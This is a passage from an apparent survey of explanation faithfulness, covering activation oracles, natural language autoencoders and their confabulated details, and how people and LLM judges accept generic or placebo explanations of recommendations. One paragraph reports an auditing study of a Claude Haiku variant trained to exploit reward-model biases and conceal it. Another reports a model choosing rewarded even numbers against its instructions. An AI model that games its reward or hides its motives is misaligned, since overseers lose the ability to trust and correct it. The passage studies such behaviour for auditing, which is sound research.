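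Bauer and colleagues had less success with rewarding good answers directly. They used reinforcement learning with a language-model judge that favoured specific answers and answers that changed when the activations came from a different context. Some scores improved and others fell, and the judge did not reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones. The researchers expect better results from natural language autoencoders, which learn to turn an activation into text that can be used to reconstruct it.

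### Agreement between repeated answers

Users can reduce an oracle's hallucinations without retraining the oracle by asking the same question several times, with some randomness, and keeping only the answers that recur. When Bauer and colleagues tried this on the Taboo game, a single answer was right 46.6 percent of the time. They then sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4 percent of the cases, and 94.3 percent of those answers were right.

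For 1,000 questions, the filter would accept 194 answers, of which about 183 are right and 11 wrong. Accepting every answer would give 466 right and 534 wrong. The filter removes nearly all the errors but also loses about 280 correct answers. Lowering the threshold keeps more correct answers but also more errors.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked whether the degree of agreement can serve as a probability. A confidence score is *calibrated* if, for example, answers with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. They tested four oracles on 20 secret words and compared agreement over 20 samples with other measures of confidence. One was the oracle's own written estimate of its confidence, given as a number. Another was *forced choice*, which picks whichever of the 20 possible words the oracle assigns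 the highest probability.

| Oracle | Right in free text | Right in forced choice | AUROC of agreement | AUROC of written confidence | AUROC of forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

Here the AUROC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than an incorrect one. The written confidence scores were useless. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. In one example from Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle gave 100 percent confidence to both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement was 75 percent for the right one and 10 percent for the wrong one.

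Agreement separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but it was not always calibrated. At the default randomness setting, the average gap between agreement and accuracy was about 6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 13 to 18 points for the other oracles. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a better setting.

An oracle can also give a generic answer when the specific information has reached it, because a generic word can be more probable than the right one. Most of the free-text errors named none of the 20 candidate words. The oracle wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", or nothing at all, yet forced choice found the right word in a third to a half of these cases. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.30 and "moon", one of the 20 candidates, 0.20, and gives every other candidate less. It will most often write "secret"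 in free text, but it will choose "moon" when limited to the candidates.

Forced choice requires a list of possible answers. A researcher looking for an unknown objective in a model has no such list and must rely on measures such as agreement among sampled answers. But agreement shows only that the answers are consistent. An oracle that gives the same number for every arithmetic problem would have perfect agreement, and a statement vague enough to fit any activation could also appear in every sample.

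Repeated sampling cannot reveal information that an oracle has learned to leave out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word, expecting the oracles to specialize in finding it. For models that gave hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the word in 94 percent of cases. Oracles trained on models hiding other words did so in 71 percent, and those trained on a model hiding the same word in only 35 percent. A simple classifier could still detect the word inside these oracles. They may have learned to ignore it because it was present throughout their training and did not help distinguish one answer from another.

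## Requiring the text to reconstruct the activation

In a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, one copy of the explained model writes a text from an activation, and a second copy has to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Unlike activation oracles, NLAs don't need questions with known answers to learn from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method at Anthropic in May 2026. Slava Chalnev had independently built a closely related system two months earlier, in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026).

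### How the two models train each other

The writing model receives an activation h in place of one word of a fixed prompt and produces a text z of a few short paragraphs. The second model, the *reconstructor*, has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z and outputs a vector AR(z). The loss is the average squared distance between this vector and the original:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

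The average covers activations from a large collection of documents and the texts that the writing model produces for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length one, so the loss depends only on directions. They report the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and returning the average every time gives 0.

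The writing model has never been given an activation in place of a word, so at first it produces nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut documents off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to write a summary listing the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The writing model learns to produce this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The FVE after the warm start is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

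The main training needs no summaries. In the version for open-weight models, each round goes as follows:

1. The writing model writes several texts for the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each text into a vector.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the writing model more likely to produce the texts whose vectors came closest to h.
4. The reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step, which moves its output for each text closer to h.

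A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-started model's word probabilities helps keep the text in readable English. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated.

### Why one text for every activation scores zero

Suppose the writing model produces "The model is processing text" for every activation. The reconstructor then has the same input each time and can only return a fixed vector c. Its loss is

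E ‖h − c‖² = E ‖h − h̄‖² + ‖h̄ − c‖²

which is smallest when c = h̄. The loss then equals the denominator in the formula for FVE, so the FVE is zero. PEPLER's training made the commonest sentence about a hotel the safest one to write, but here a sentence common to all cases earns nothing.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, tested this directly on Qwen2.5-7B. They added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary, and the writing model learned to end every text with it. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of 780 reinforcement learning steps. They attribute this to the 150-token limit on texts, since a constant sentence took up room that the writing model could use for words that varied with the activation.

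A fairly general text can still score well. Suppose the activations are the single numbers 1, 3, 7 and 9, which have a mean of 5 and a variance of 10. A text that distinguishes only "low" from "high" lets the reconstructor return 2 or 8, for an average squared error of 1 and an FVE of 0.9. Giving the exact number would add only 0.1.

With real activations, naming the word at which the researchers took the activation seems to account for much of the reconstruction score. *Some observations about NLA explanations* (2026) describes texts from an NLA for Gemma 3 12B, nearly all of which had three parts: the kind of document, a quotation from the context, and the current word. Deleting the part about the current word greatly increased the reconstruction error, while deleting both of the other parts had little effect. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA whose warm start used only the part about the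 current word, and it reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the normal one. Vague remarks about the document as a whole therefore do little to lower the writing model's score.

The text can also leave out information that the activation contains. Chalnev's descriptions of activations from Qwen3-8B were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7 percent of cases. But when the model was working on multiplications with two-digit answers, none of 50 descriptions gave the exact answer. Most mentioned 5, 10, 12 or 15 regardless of the problem, and only about half included the correct first digit. A linear classifier recovered that digit from the same activations every time. How much a piece of information lowers the loss depends on how far it moves the reconstructed vector, and the answer to a multiplication may move it very little.

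### Where truth and readability come from

The loss depends only on how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original, not on whether the text is true. If the writing model always wrote "cat" for activations about dogs, the reconstructor could learn this code and rebuild the activations perfectly. It could also learn to decode gibberish. In some early runs without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the text become garbled while FVE went up.

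The finished NLAs showed little sign of a hidden code. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing got steadily worse during training, though. Copying out the input would be another shortcut. The NLAs quoted parts of it, but for many activations they could not copy it all because the text had to be shorter than the input passage.

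Zhang and Turner showed how little the loss does to enforce truth. They trained a second NLA on warm-start summaries that Claude had written to be false, and then had Claude Opus 4.8 score the finished texts' claims against the input, giving partial credit:

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Truth score after warm start | Final truth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
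| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The false claims survived, unlike the sentence about Carthage, because they varied with the input and so helped the reconstructor. The false summaries usually quoted the final word correctly, though, which may explain much of the high FVE. Zhang and Turner used one fairly small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, and larger NLAs make fewer false claims. But the experiment shows that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true.

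### Informativeness over training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the texts at least become more informative. They checked whether the text revealed certain information in five settings where they could expect the activation to contain it. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models tested, although some gains were small. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on the classification questions rose from 83 to 86 percent. The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best scores in four of the five settings, so FVE is a poor guide for comparing NLAs of different models.

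A language model that read the original input would probably do well on all five tests. The scores therefore show that the texts contain information about the input, but not that they contain anything beyond it.

An auditing exercise came closer to testing that. Researchers had trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. An automated auditor then tried to discover the motive without access to the training data. According to Anthropic, it succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent with other tools. The NLA's training data did not mention the biases, but its writing model started as a copy of the model under investigation, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than the activation. An auditor looking for a lead can use the text either way, but an explanation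 of what the model was computing at that moment has to come from the activation.

### True themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the input one by one. According to Zhang and Turner, who cite the figures, 64 percent of claims about themes were true, compared with 28 percent about particular people or things and 24 percent about finer details. For example, an NLA may correctly identify the dynasty a passage is about but name a king the passage never mentions. Chalnev saw the same pattern. In one of his examples, Alice gives apples to Bob in the input, but Sarah gives away marbles in the description.

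Claims that recurred in the texts for neighbouring words were more often true, and deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Both signs distinguished true claims from false ones only loosely. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the second result suggests that training should gradually reduce it. Denamganaï likewise found that reconstruction barely favours a true account over one that differs in a single claim.

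False details may persist because they help reconstruct the activation. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, where about 90 percent of the names, numbers and quotations in the texts had no support in the input. Swapping these specifics for others of the same kind, such as "Bing Maps" for "Stripe Payment", lowered FVE by 0.219. Rewriting the general descriptions while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. A wrong name that resembles the right one can still place the reconstructed activation in roughly the right region, while a random substitute moves it elsewhere.

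Anthropic advises reading NLA texts for their themes and confirming findings by other methods. This lowers the risk of believing an invented detail, but it leaves the reader with the more generic part of the explanation. The error rates also apply only to claims about the input, which anyone can check. Nobody has an equivalent figure for claims about what the model was planning or suspecting.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

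One way to test a claim about a plan is to alter it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's text for the line break, before the second line had begun, already mentioned a rabbit repeatedly. The researchers then did the following:

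1. They edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, giving Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original).
3. They added this difference to the real activation at the line break, much as an activation oracle receives its vectors but with an adjustable strength α: h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

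At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were muddled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

This is good evidence that the activation influenced the rhyme, but it supports only the part of the text that the researchers edited. The same text quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Both versions included this phrase, so its effect would largely cancel in the subtraction.

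The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so steering with the difference might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steering with the difference increased odd answers more than steering with a random vector did. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

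Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the change as evidence that the text captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld propose the weaker reading that the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised, because the difference vector carries the content of the edit. The original state could have been a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers, and steering would have the same effect in all three cases.

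### Rewarding more than the average

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, separated usefulness from truth and then tried to improve the training signal. They gave the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three judging jobs with different information:

- **Usefulness.** The judge sees only the NLA's text. It answers questions about 12 properties of the source, picks the real continuation out of ten, and predicts whether the explained model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification.
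- **Support.** The judge sees the text and the source, splits the text into separate claims and marks each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The share in the last two groups is the *assertion risk*. Claims about hidden computation or upcoming text don't count.
- **Writing.** The judge sees only the text and counts defects such as unclear wording, contradictions and repetition.

In one example, the source gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's text correctly says that the source is discussing someone's real name, but gives the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

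Anthropic had released four NLAs for open-weight models. Given their texts, the judge picked the real continuation 97 to 99 percent of the time, but 76 to 93 percent of the claims it checked were unsupported or contradicted. Lek and colleagues then retrained NLAs for three models and measured them during training. An index combining assertion risk and writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that increase over a training run will correlate, so this alone doesn't show that better reconstruction causes more false claims.

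The texts became more specific over the same period. Lek and colleagues paired similar sources that gave opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" for the question of who lent it. They divided the probability that the judge answered correctly after reading the right source's text by the probability after reading the other source's text. The average logarithm of this ratio rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4. Because the two answers' probabilities sum to one and each text serves both roles, this means the typical odds on the correct answer rose from between 2:1 and 3:1 to between 3:1 and 11:1. A text that said only that someone had lent a book would leave the odds at 1:1.

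Lek and colleagues then identified a kind of information that the usual loss can't reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The average is (0, 0). The text "horizontal" rules out half the candidates, but the remaining two also average (0, 0), so the best reconstruction is no better than before and the writing model isn't rewarded, even though the text is true and informative.

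Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the text to help remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5), which is nearly as close to (0, 1). At the noise level in the paper's example, the best estimate without the text works out to about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The text "horizontal" rules out (0, 1), so the best estimate becomes (0.91, 0) and the error falls to about 0.01. The reward adds up such errors over a range of noise levels. Intermediate levels matter most, because a nearly clean copy reveals the activation regardless of the text, and pure noise brings back the original problem.

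| Explained model | Training | Properties of source | Model's behaviour | Assertion risk | Writing defects per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual loss | 79.7 | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Usual loss | 84.2 | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Usual loss | 77.5 | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
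| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The third column is accuracy in percent, and the fourth is an F1 score out of 100. For all three models, Flow-NLA's texts contained fewer false claims, were better written and were about as useful. Going by the four-direction example, a reward for extra information should also have made the texts more informative, but it did not. On the paired sources, Flow-NLA did slightly worse than the usual loss for Qwen and Gemma. Part of the drop in assertion risk could therefore come from more general claims, which are easier to get right, and the support judge does not rate how specific a claim is. Flow-NLA also scores texts with a smoothed average of recent reconstructors, so the two methods differ in more than their loss.

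Well over half the claims were still unsupported or contradicted. Under Flow-NLA, assertion risk stayed near or below its level after the warm start, so most of the problem existed before reinforcement learning began.

Claims can also be checked directly as part of the reward. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes adding a reward term for the share of names and numbers in a text that a program finds in the input. Over 800 steps, this share rose from 12 to 42 percent while FVE stayed at about 0.42, so true details were evidently as useful for reconstruction as false ones. But the writing model could raise its score by naming only the things it is surest of, and a reader could find every credited name in the input anyway. The program also can't check claims about a plan that the model being explained has not yet put into words.

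## Why readers and automatic judges accept generic explanations

Some readers in the film study complained that their explanations could apply to anyone, but the typical rating was still favourable. Long before language models existed, psychologists found that people readily accept general statements as descriptions of themselves. They have also studied whether people accept a reason without considering its content.

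### One personality sketch for 39 students

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Bertram Forer described a trick he played on his introductory psychology class. He gave 39 students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later handed each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself," and most of them came from a newsstand astrology book. The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their personality. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, and five a lower mark, for an average of 4.26.

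Most of the statements seemed true to the students, so they were not simply careless. On average they marked 10.2 of the 13 as true, and 38 of the 39 students agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. If we trust their answers, the informativeness of that statement is −log₂(38/39) ≈ 0.04 bits. Forer called such statements "universally valid". He argued that people differ mainly in how strongly they show a trait, so stating that someone has it tells us little about them. But a person reading the sketch recognises the trait in herself and often fails to notice it in others. Similarly, a viewer who reads that a film's deep characters will suit her knows that she likes deep characters, but she can't see how many other viewers received the same sentence.

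The students also approved of the questionnaire that had supposedly produced the sketch, though they had no evidence about it. Those who accepted more of the statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but they did not tend to rate the questionnaire higher. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2 but the questionnaire a 4. A user who likes an explanation may similarly conclude that the recommender understands her.

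Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect, and it is easy to reproduce. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect*, 2,269 psychology students took a fake test online. About 85 percent rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77 percent were willing to use it in their future work.

### Reasons with nothing in them

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested whether a reason needs any content to persuade people. An experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first, sometimes adding a real reason and sometimes an empty one. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

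| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

Everyone at a copying machine has to make copies, so the second reason is true of every request. It worked as well as the real reason when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people habitually grant favours that come with a reason, and consider the reason's content only when agreeing would inconvenience them. If so, explanations of film recommendations would get little scrutiny, because a bad film wastes only an evening.

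The evidence for this is much weaker than for the Barnum effect. The rise from 60 to 93 percent is a difference of five people, from 9 of 15 to 14 of 15. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports two later copying-machine experiments, with 42 and 96 people, and neither replicated the result. In another experiment from the same paper, fewer people agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they evidently paid attention to what the reason was.

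Researchers have since tested empty reasons, which they call *placebo explanations*, on users of algorithms. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother with a mock nutrition app. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebos, such as a statement that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third saw real explanations, which said that the app used the details to calculate calorie needs and nutritional values. Two of the ten people without explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw placebos and all ten who saw real explanations. Eight people in the placebo group also said the explanations made the algorithm easier to understand.

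The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the instructions said that the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. Groups this small can only suggest an effect.

Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, found no such effect among 37 teenagers using a mathematics website called Wiski. The placebo explanation, that the site recommended an exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated", did not raise trust significantly compared with no explanation. Real explanations, which estimated how many attempts the student would need, raised a combined measure of trust but not the answers to a single direct question about it. This study was also small, but each student saw an explanation after each of five exercises, and the repetition may have made it more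 obvious that the placebo gave no real reason.

Plausible but unfaithful explanations have also had mixed effects. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used an unreliable system on a task where they could hardly judge its accuracy, and those who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted it more than those who saw only its predictions. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to pick winners and losers of the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer users followed the AI when it came with such explanations. People may be harder to sway when they already have an opinion.

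Generic explanations probably work more like Forer's personality sketch than like the reasons given in the copying-machine study. "Because the algorithm calculated it" is obviously empty, but a sentence about gripping action and deep characters appears to describe both the film and the reader.

### Convincing reasons for a popularity list

Automatic judges, meaning language models that rate explanations, have no personality for a text to flatter. Oshchepkov and Tommasel nevertheless found that such a judge preferred flattering text to an accurate reason. They built three recommenders for songs and three for films. The first of each kind looks for users with similar histories, the second uses 64 latent factors, and the third ranks items by popularity without considering the user at all. They sampled 50 users from each dataset, took the top five recommendations from each recommender, and explained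 every recommendation in five ways:

- A fixed template gives a reason suited to the recommender.
- A minimal prompt gives the writing model the item and one sentence about how the recommender works.
- Three further prompts add the user's profile, including age, favourite genres or artists, and recent activity. One asks simply for an explanation, one asks the model to reason first, and one asks it to write as a critic.

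This makes 2 × 50 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 7,500 explanations. GPT-4.1-mini wrote all except the templates, then rated every explanation from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, transparency, satisfaction and accuracy. The table gives the average of the four ratings. In cells with two figures, the first is for music and the second for films.

| Recommender | Template | Minimal prompt | Prompts with the user's profile |
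|---|---|---|---|
| Similar users | 3.75, 3.76 | 4.17, 3.76 | 4.15 to 4.45 |
| Latent factors | 3.71, 3.71 | 3.62, 3.68 | 4.21 to 4.51 |
| Popularity | 1.93, 2.34 | 2.53, 3.05 | 4.03 to 4.18 |

The templates for the popularity list mentioned the item's broad appeal, which was the only reason it was recommended. The judge gave them 1.01 for transparency on music, almost the lowest possible score, and 1.92 on films. When the prompt included the user's profile, the writing model could instead connect the item to the user's tastes. These texts scored 3.40 to 3.71 for transparency, although the user's tastes had played no part in the recommendation.

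The accuracy ratings had the same problem. They measured whether an explanation was consistent with the user's known preferences. The judge received only the user's profile, the item and the explanation. It had no information about how the recommender had chosen the item, so it couldn't penalise a false reason. The true templates scored 2.76 and 3.27 for accuracy, while the profile-based texts scored 4.46 to 4.75.

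The profile-based texts could mention a particular user's favourite artists, so they were not necessarily generic. But like the spy-film explanation of *The Bourne Identity*, they could be true of both the user and the item without explaining why the recommender selected the item.

The judge was the same model that wrote the texts, so it may have scored its own style higher. That can't explain the whole result, because the same judge gave average scores above 3.7 to explanations that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B wrote with the user's profile in the prompt. The judge could still score fluent prose higher than templates in general, and the study had no human ratings to compare with its scores.

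Oshchepkov and Tommasel conclude that language models act as "equalizers", and that designers could use them to add good explanations to simple or opaque recommenders. They also warn that these explanations may persuade users without reflecting how the system works. This warning seems to undercut their conclusion. If a popularity list and a personalized recommender get nearly the same score, the score is a poor measure of how well the text explains either one.

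### Invented viewing histories

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, compared automatic judges with people. Their film recommender searches a network of facts and returns the path that led to each recommendation. One path linked *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, to *Dark Water* because both are dramas. A language model, gpt-oss 120b, explained 989 recommendations under 18 prompt conditions, which varied in whether the prompt included the path, the user's viewing history, a description of the user's expertise, and the goal of making the system more transparent.

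When the prompt contained nothing about the user's preferences, the writing model invented details, such as films the user had watched or a genre the user liked. Two other models the researchers tried did the same.

Fourteen language models then rated all the explanations on six qualities, and 216 people rated a sample from five of the conditions. The ratings run from 1 to 5, averaged over the six qualities:

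| What the prompt included | People | Judge models |
|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, transparency goal | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Lay reader, transparency goal, viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Lay reader, viewing history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| Path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave the highest ratings to the condition in which the writing model had no information about the user's history or how the recommender worked. They gave the lowest ratings to the only condition that included the actual path. The judge models also rated that condition lowest, by a wider margin.

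The experiment shows that explanations could invent the user's tastes and still get the highest rating, but it doesn't show that people prefer false explanations. The path-based texts may have lost because they were short. They averaged only about 28 words, and both people and models tended to rate longer texts higher, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.51. The participants were also judging explanations meant for other users, so they couldn't check an invented history against their own memory. Wardatzky and colleagues acknowledge that people might notice false claims about themselves more easily.

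The transparency ratings are especially hard to defend. Both people and models rated explanations as more transparent when the writing model's prompt named transparency as a goal. But in the conditions that people saw, the prompts with this goal contained no information about the recommender, so the writing model could only make its text sound more transparent. People also gave their highest average rating, 3.78, to the statement that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations, even though four of the five conditions gave the writing model no information about the recommender that could help with this.

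### How far automatic judges can be trusted

Wardatzky and colleagues also measured how well the raters agreed with each other, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The judge models with 120 billion or more parameters reached 0.21, and those with 30 billion or fewer reached 0.03. Human raters fell between the two, at 0.04 to 0.11 depending on the condition. A single rating, from a person or a model, is therefore very weak evidence of an explanation's quality.

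Rankings were more consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.66 between pairs of judge models on a scale from −1 to 1. The model closest to the human ratings, a version of Grok, had a rank correlation of 0.41 with them. Wardatzky and colleagues suggest using large models to narrow down a long list of designs before testing the best ones on people. That seems reasonable for finding texts people will like, but a judge chosen for its agreement with human ratings will also overlook the same things people do. In this study, a judge that reproduced the human ranking more closely would have been more likely to discard the factual explanations.

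The explanation also easily influenced the judges' ratings of the film itself. One of the six statements they rated was that the recommended film was of high quality and fitted the user's taste. The film and the user stayed the same across the 18 conditions, but every model's average rating for this statement changed with the explanation. DeepSeek's average ranged from 1.33 to 3.11. Forer's students similarly endorsed a questionnaire because they liked a sketch.

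A language model can still detect false explanations, but it needs the relevant facts and must be asked about them. The judges saw only three films from each user's history, so they often couldn't check an invented claim, and none of the six statements was about whether the text was true. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues caught all 60 scrambled cases by having a language model extract each text's claims and then comparing those claims with the SHAP table.

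### Whether people prefer specific explanations

If readers accept generic text so easily, a specific explanation might bring no higher ratings. The evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, 759 people in the United States received film recommendations with no explanation, with a generic one about the film, or with a contextualized one that linked it to films they had watched. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the texts. The averages on a seven-point scale were:

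| What participants rated | None | Generic | Contextualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Persuasiveness and satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Practical help in deciding | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

Generic explanations were no better than none, and they seemed to make people less willing to watch the film. Contextualized explanations did best on every measure, but their lead over generic ones on practical help was not significant. These comparisons treat each person's ratings (up to ten) as if they came from different people. Feng and colleagues also ran a regression that accounts for this. In it, contextualized explanations still significantly raised understanding and willingness to watch compared with no explanation, but the other two gains and the harm from generic text were no longer significant.

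The first row also shows that some of these ratings can be high without any explanation. People who received none averaged 4.94 across the statements in that row, well above the midpoint of 4, even though one statement was that the text helped them understand what the recommendation was based on. They may have been thinking of the film's summary.

Silva (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Explainable Recommender Systems*, found no consistent advantage for explanations based on a person's preferences. Ninety-four people each named three films they liked and three they disliked, then received four recommendations and two warnings about films to avoid. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose two of the recommended films, and the other two were drawn at random from a list of popular films. GPT-3.5 wrote some of the explanations from the person's preferences and others without them. For the films GPT-3.5 had chosen,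 people found the explanations based on their preferences no more personal, convincing or helpful than the generic ones.

Silva offers a possible reason for this. Both kinds of text often addressed the reader as "you", which can make a text feel personal even when nothing in it is about the reader. The generic texts also relied heavily on praise and criticism. About 64 percent of their sentences argued from an evaluation, such as good reviews or strong performances, compared with 26 percent in the texts based on preferences.

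The two studies may differ partly because of which films people were judging. Feng and colleagues asked only about films that participants had not seen. In Silva's study, people already knew about three-quarters of the films that GPT-3.5 chose and half of the random ones. Someone who knows a film can judge it without help, so a link to her other favourites adds little. When the film was unfamiliar, explanations based on preferences did better than generic ones at helping people judge whether they would like it and at persuading them. They also felt more personal when the film was a random choice.

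The results also conflict less than their summaries suggest. Participants in both studies answered nearly the same question about whether the text helped them determine how well they would like the film. Silva found no overall difference between specific and generic text on this question, and Feng and colleagues found none on the group of questions that included it. The clearest gain Feng and colleagues found was in understanding what the recommendation was based on, which Silva did not ask about. Feng and colleagues also used a newer language model and a larger sample, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

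Neither study shows that the more specific explanations were better grounded. Feng and colleagues report that the writing model treated watching a film as a sign of liking it, which was sometimes wrong. Silva separately tested the faithfulness of explanations for film, song and book recommendations from four language models. The test estimated how much each item in the user's history had influenced a recommendation and checked whether the explanation gave the influential items corresponding weight. The explanations often failed this test. The 94 people had rated different texts, so the study can't show whether less faithful explanations got lower ratings.

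### What ratings can and can't measure

Suppose two services recommend the same film to the same viewer. One recommends it because viewers with similar histories loved it, and the other because it is this week's most popular film. Both tell her, "Viewers with your taste loved this film." This explanation is faithful only for the first service, but she cannot see how either one works, so she will rate it the same in both cases. Surveying more viewers or asking more questions about satisfaction would not reveal the difference, because the ratings depend only on what viewers can see. The same is true of a judge model given the same information.

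Readers have even less basis for judging explanations of a language model's activations. A viewer can reject an explanation that says she likes war films if she doesn't, but readers have no personal knowledge of what a model was computing at its eighteenth layer.

Forer reached much the same conclusion about personality tests. He argued that when a statement is true of nearly everyone, a client's agreement with it is no evidence that the test works. He thought a test should have to make a variety of correct predictions that differ from client to client.

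Defenders of ratings can reply that grounding is only one thing a user might want. Silva cites a widely used list of seven goals for explanations, which includes satisfaction, persuasiveness and helping people make good decisions as well as transparency. An explanation can help someone choose a film even if it doesn't reflect the recommender's calculation, and a good description may be more useful to them than an accurate account of matrix factorization. One man Feng and colleagues interviewed said the texts had helped him see that the recommended films weren't for him.

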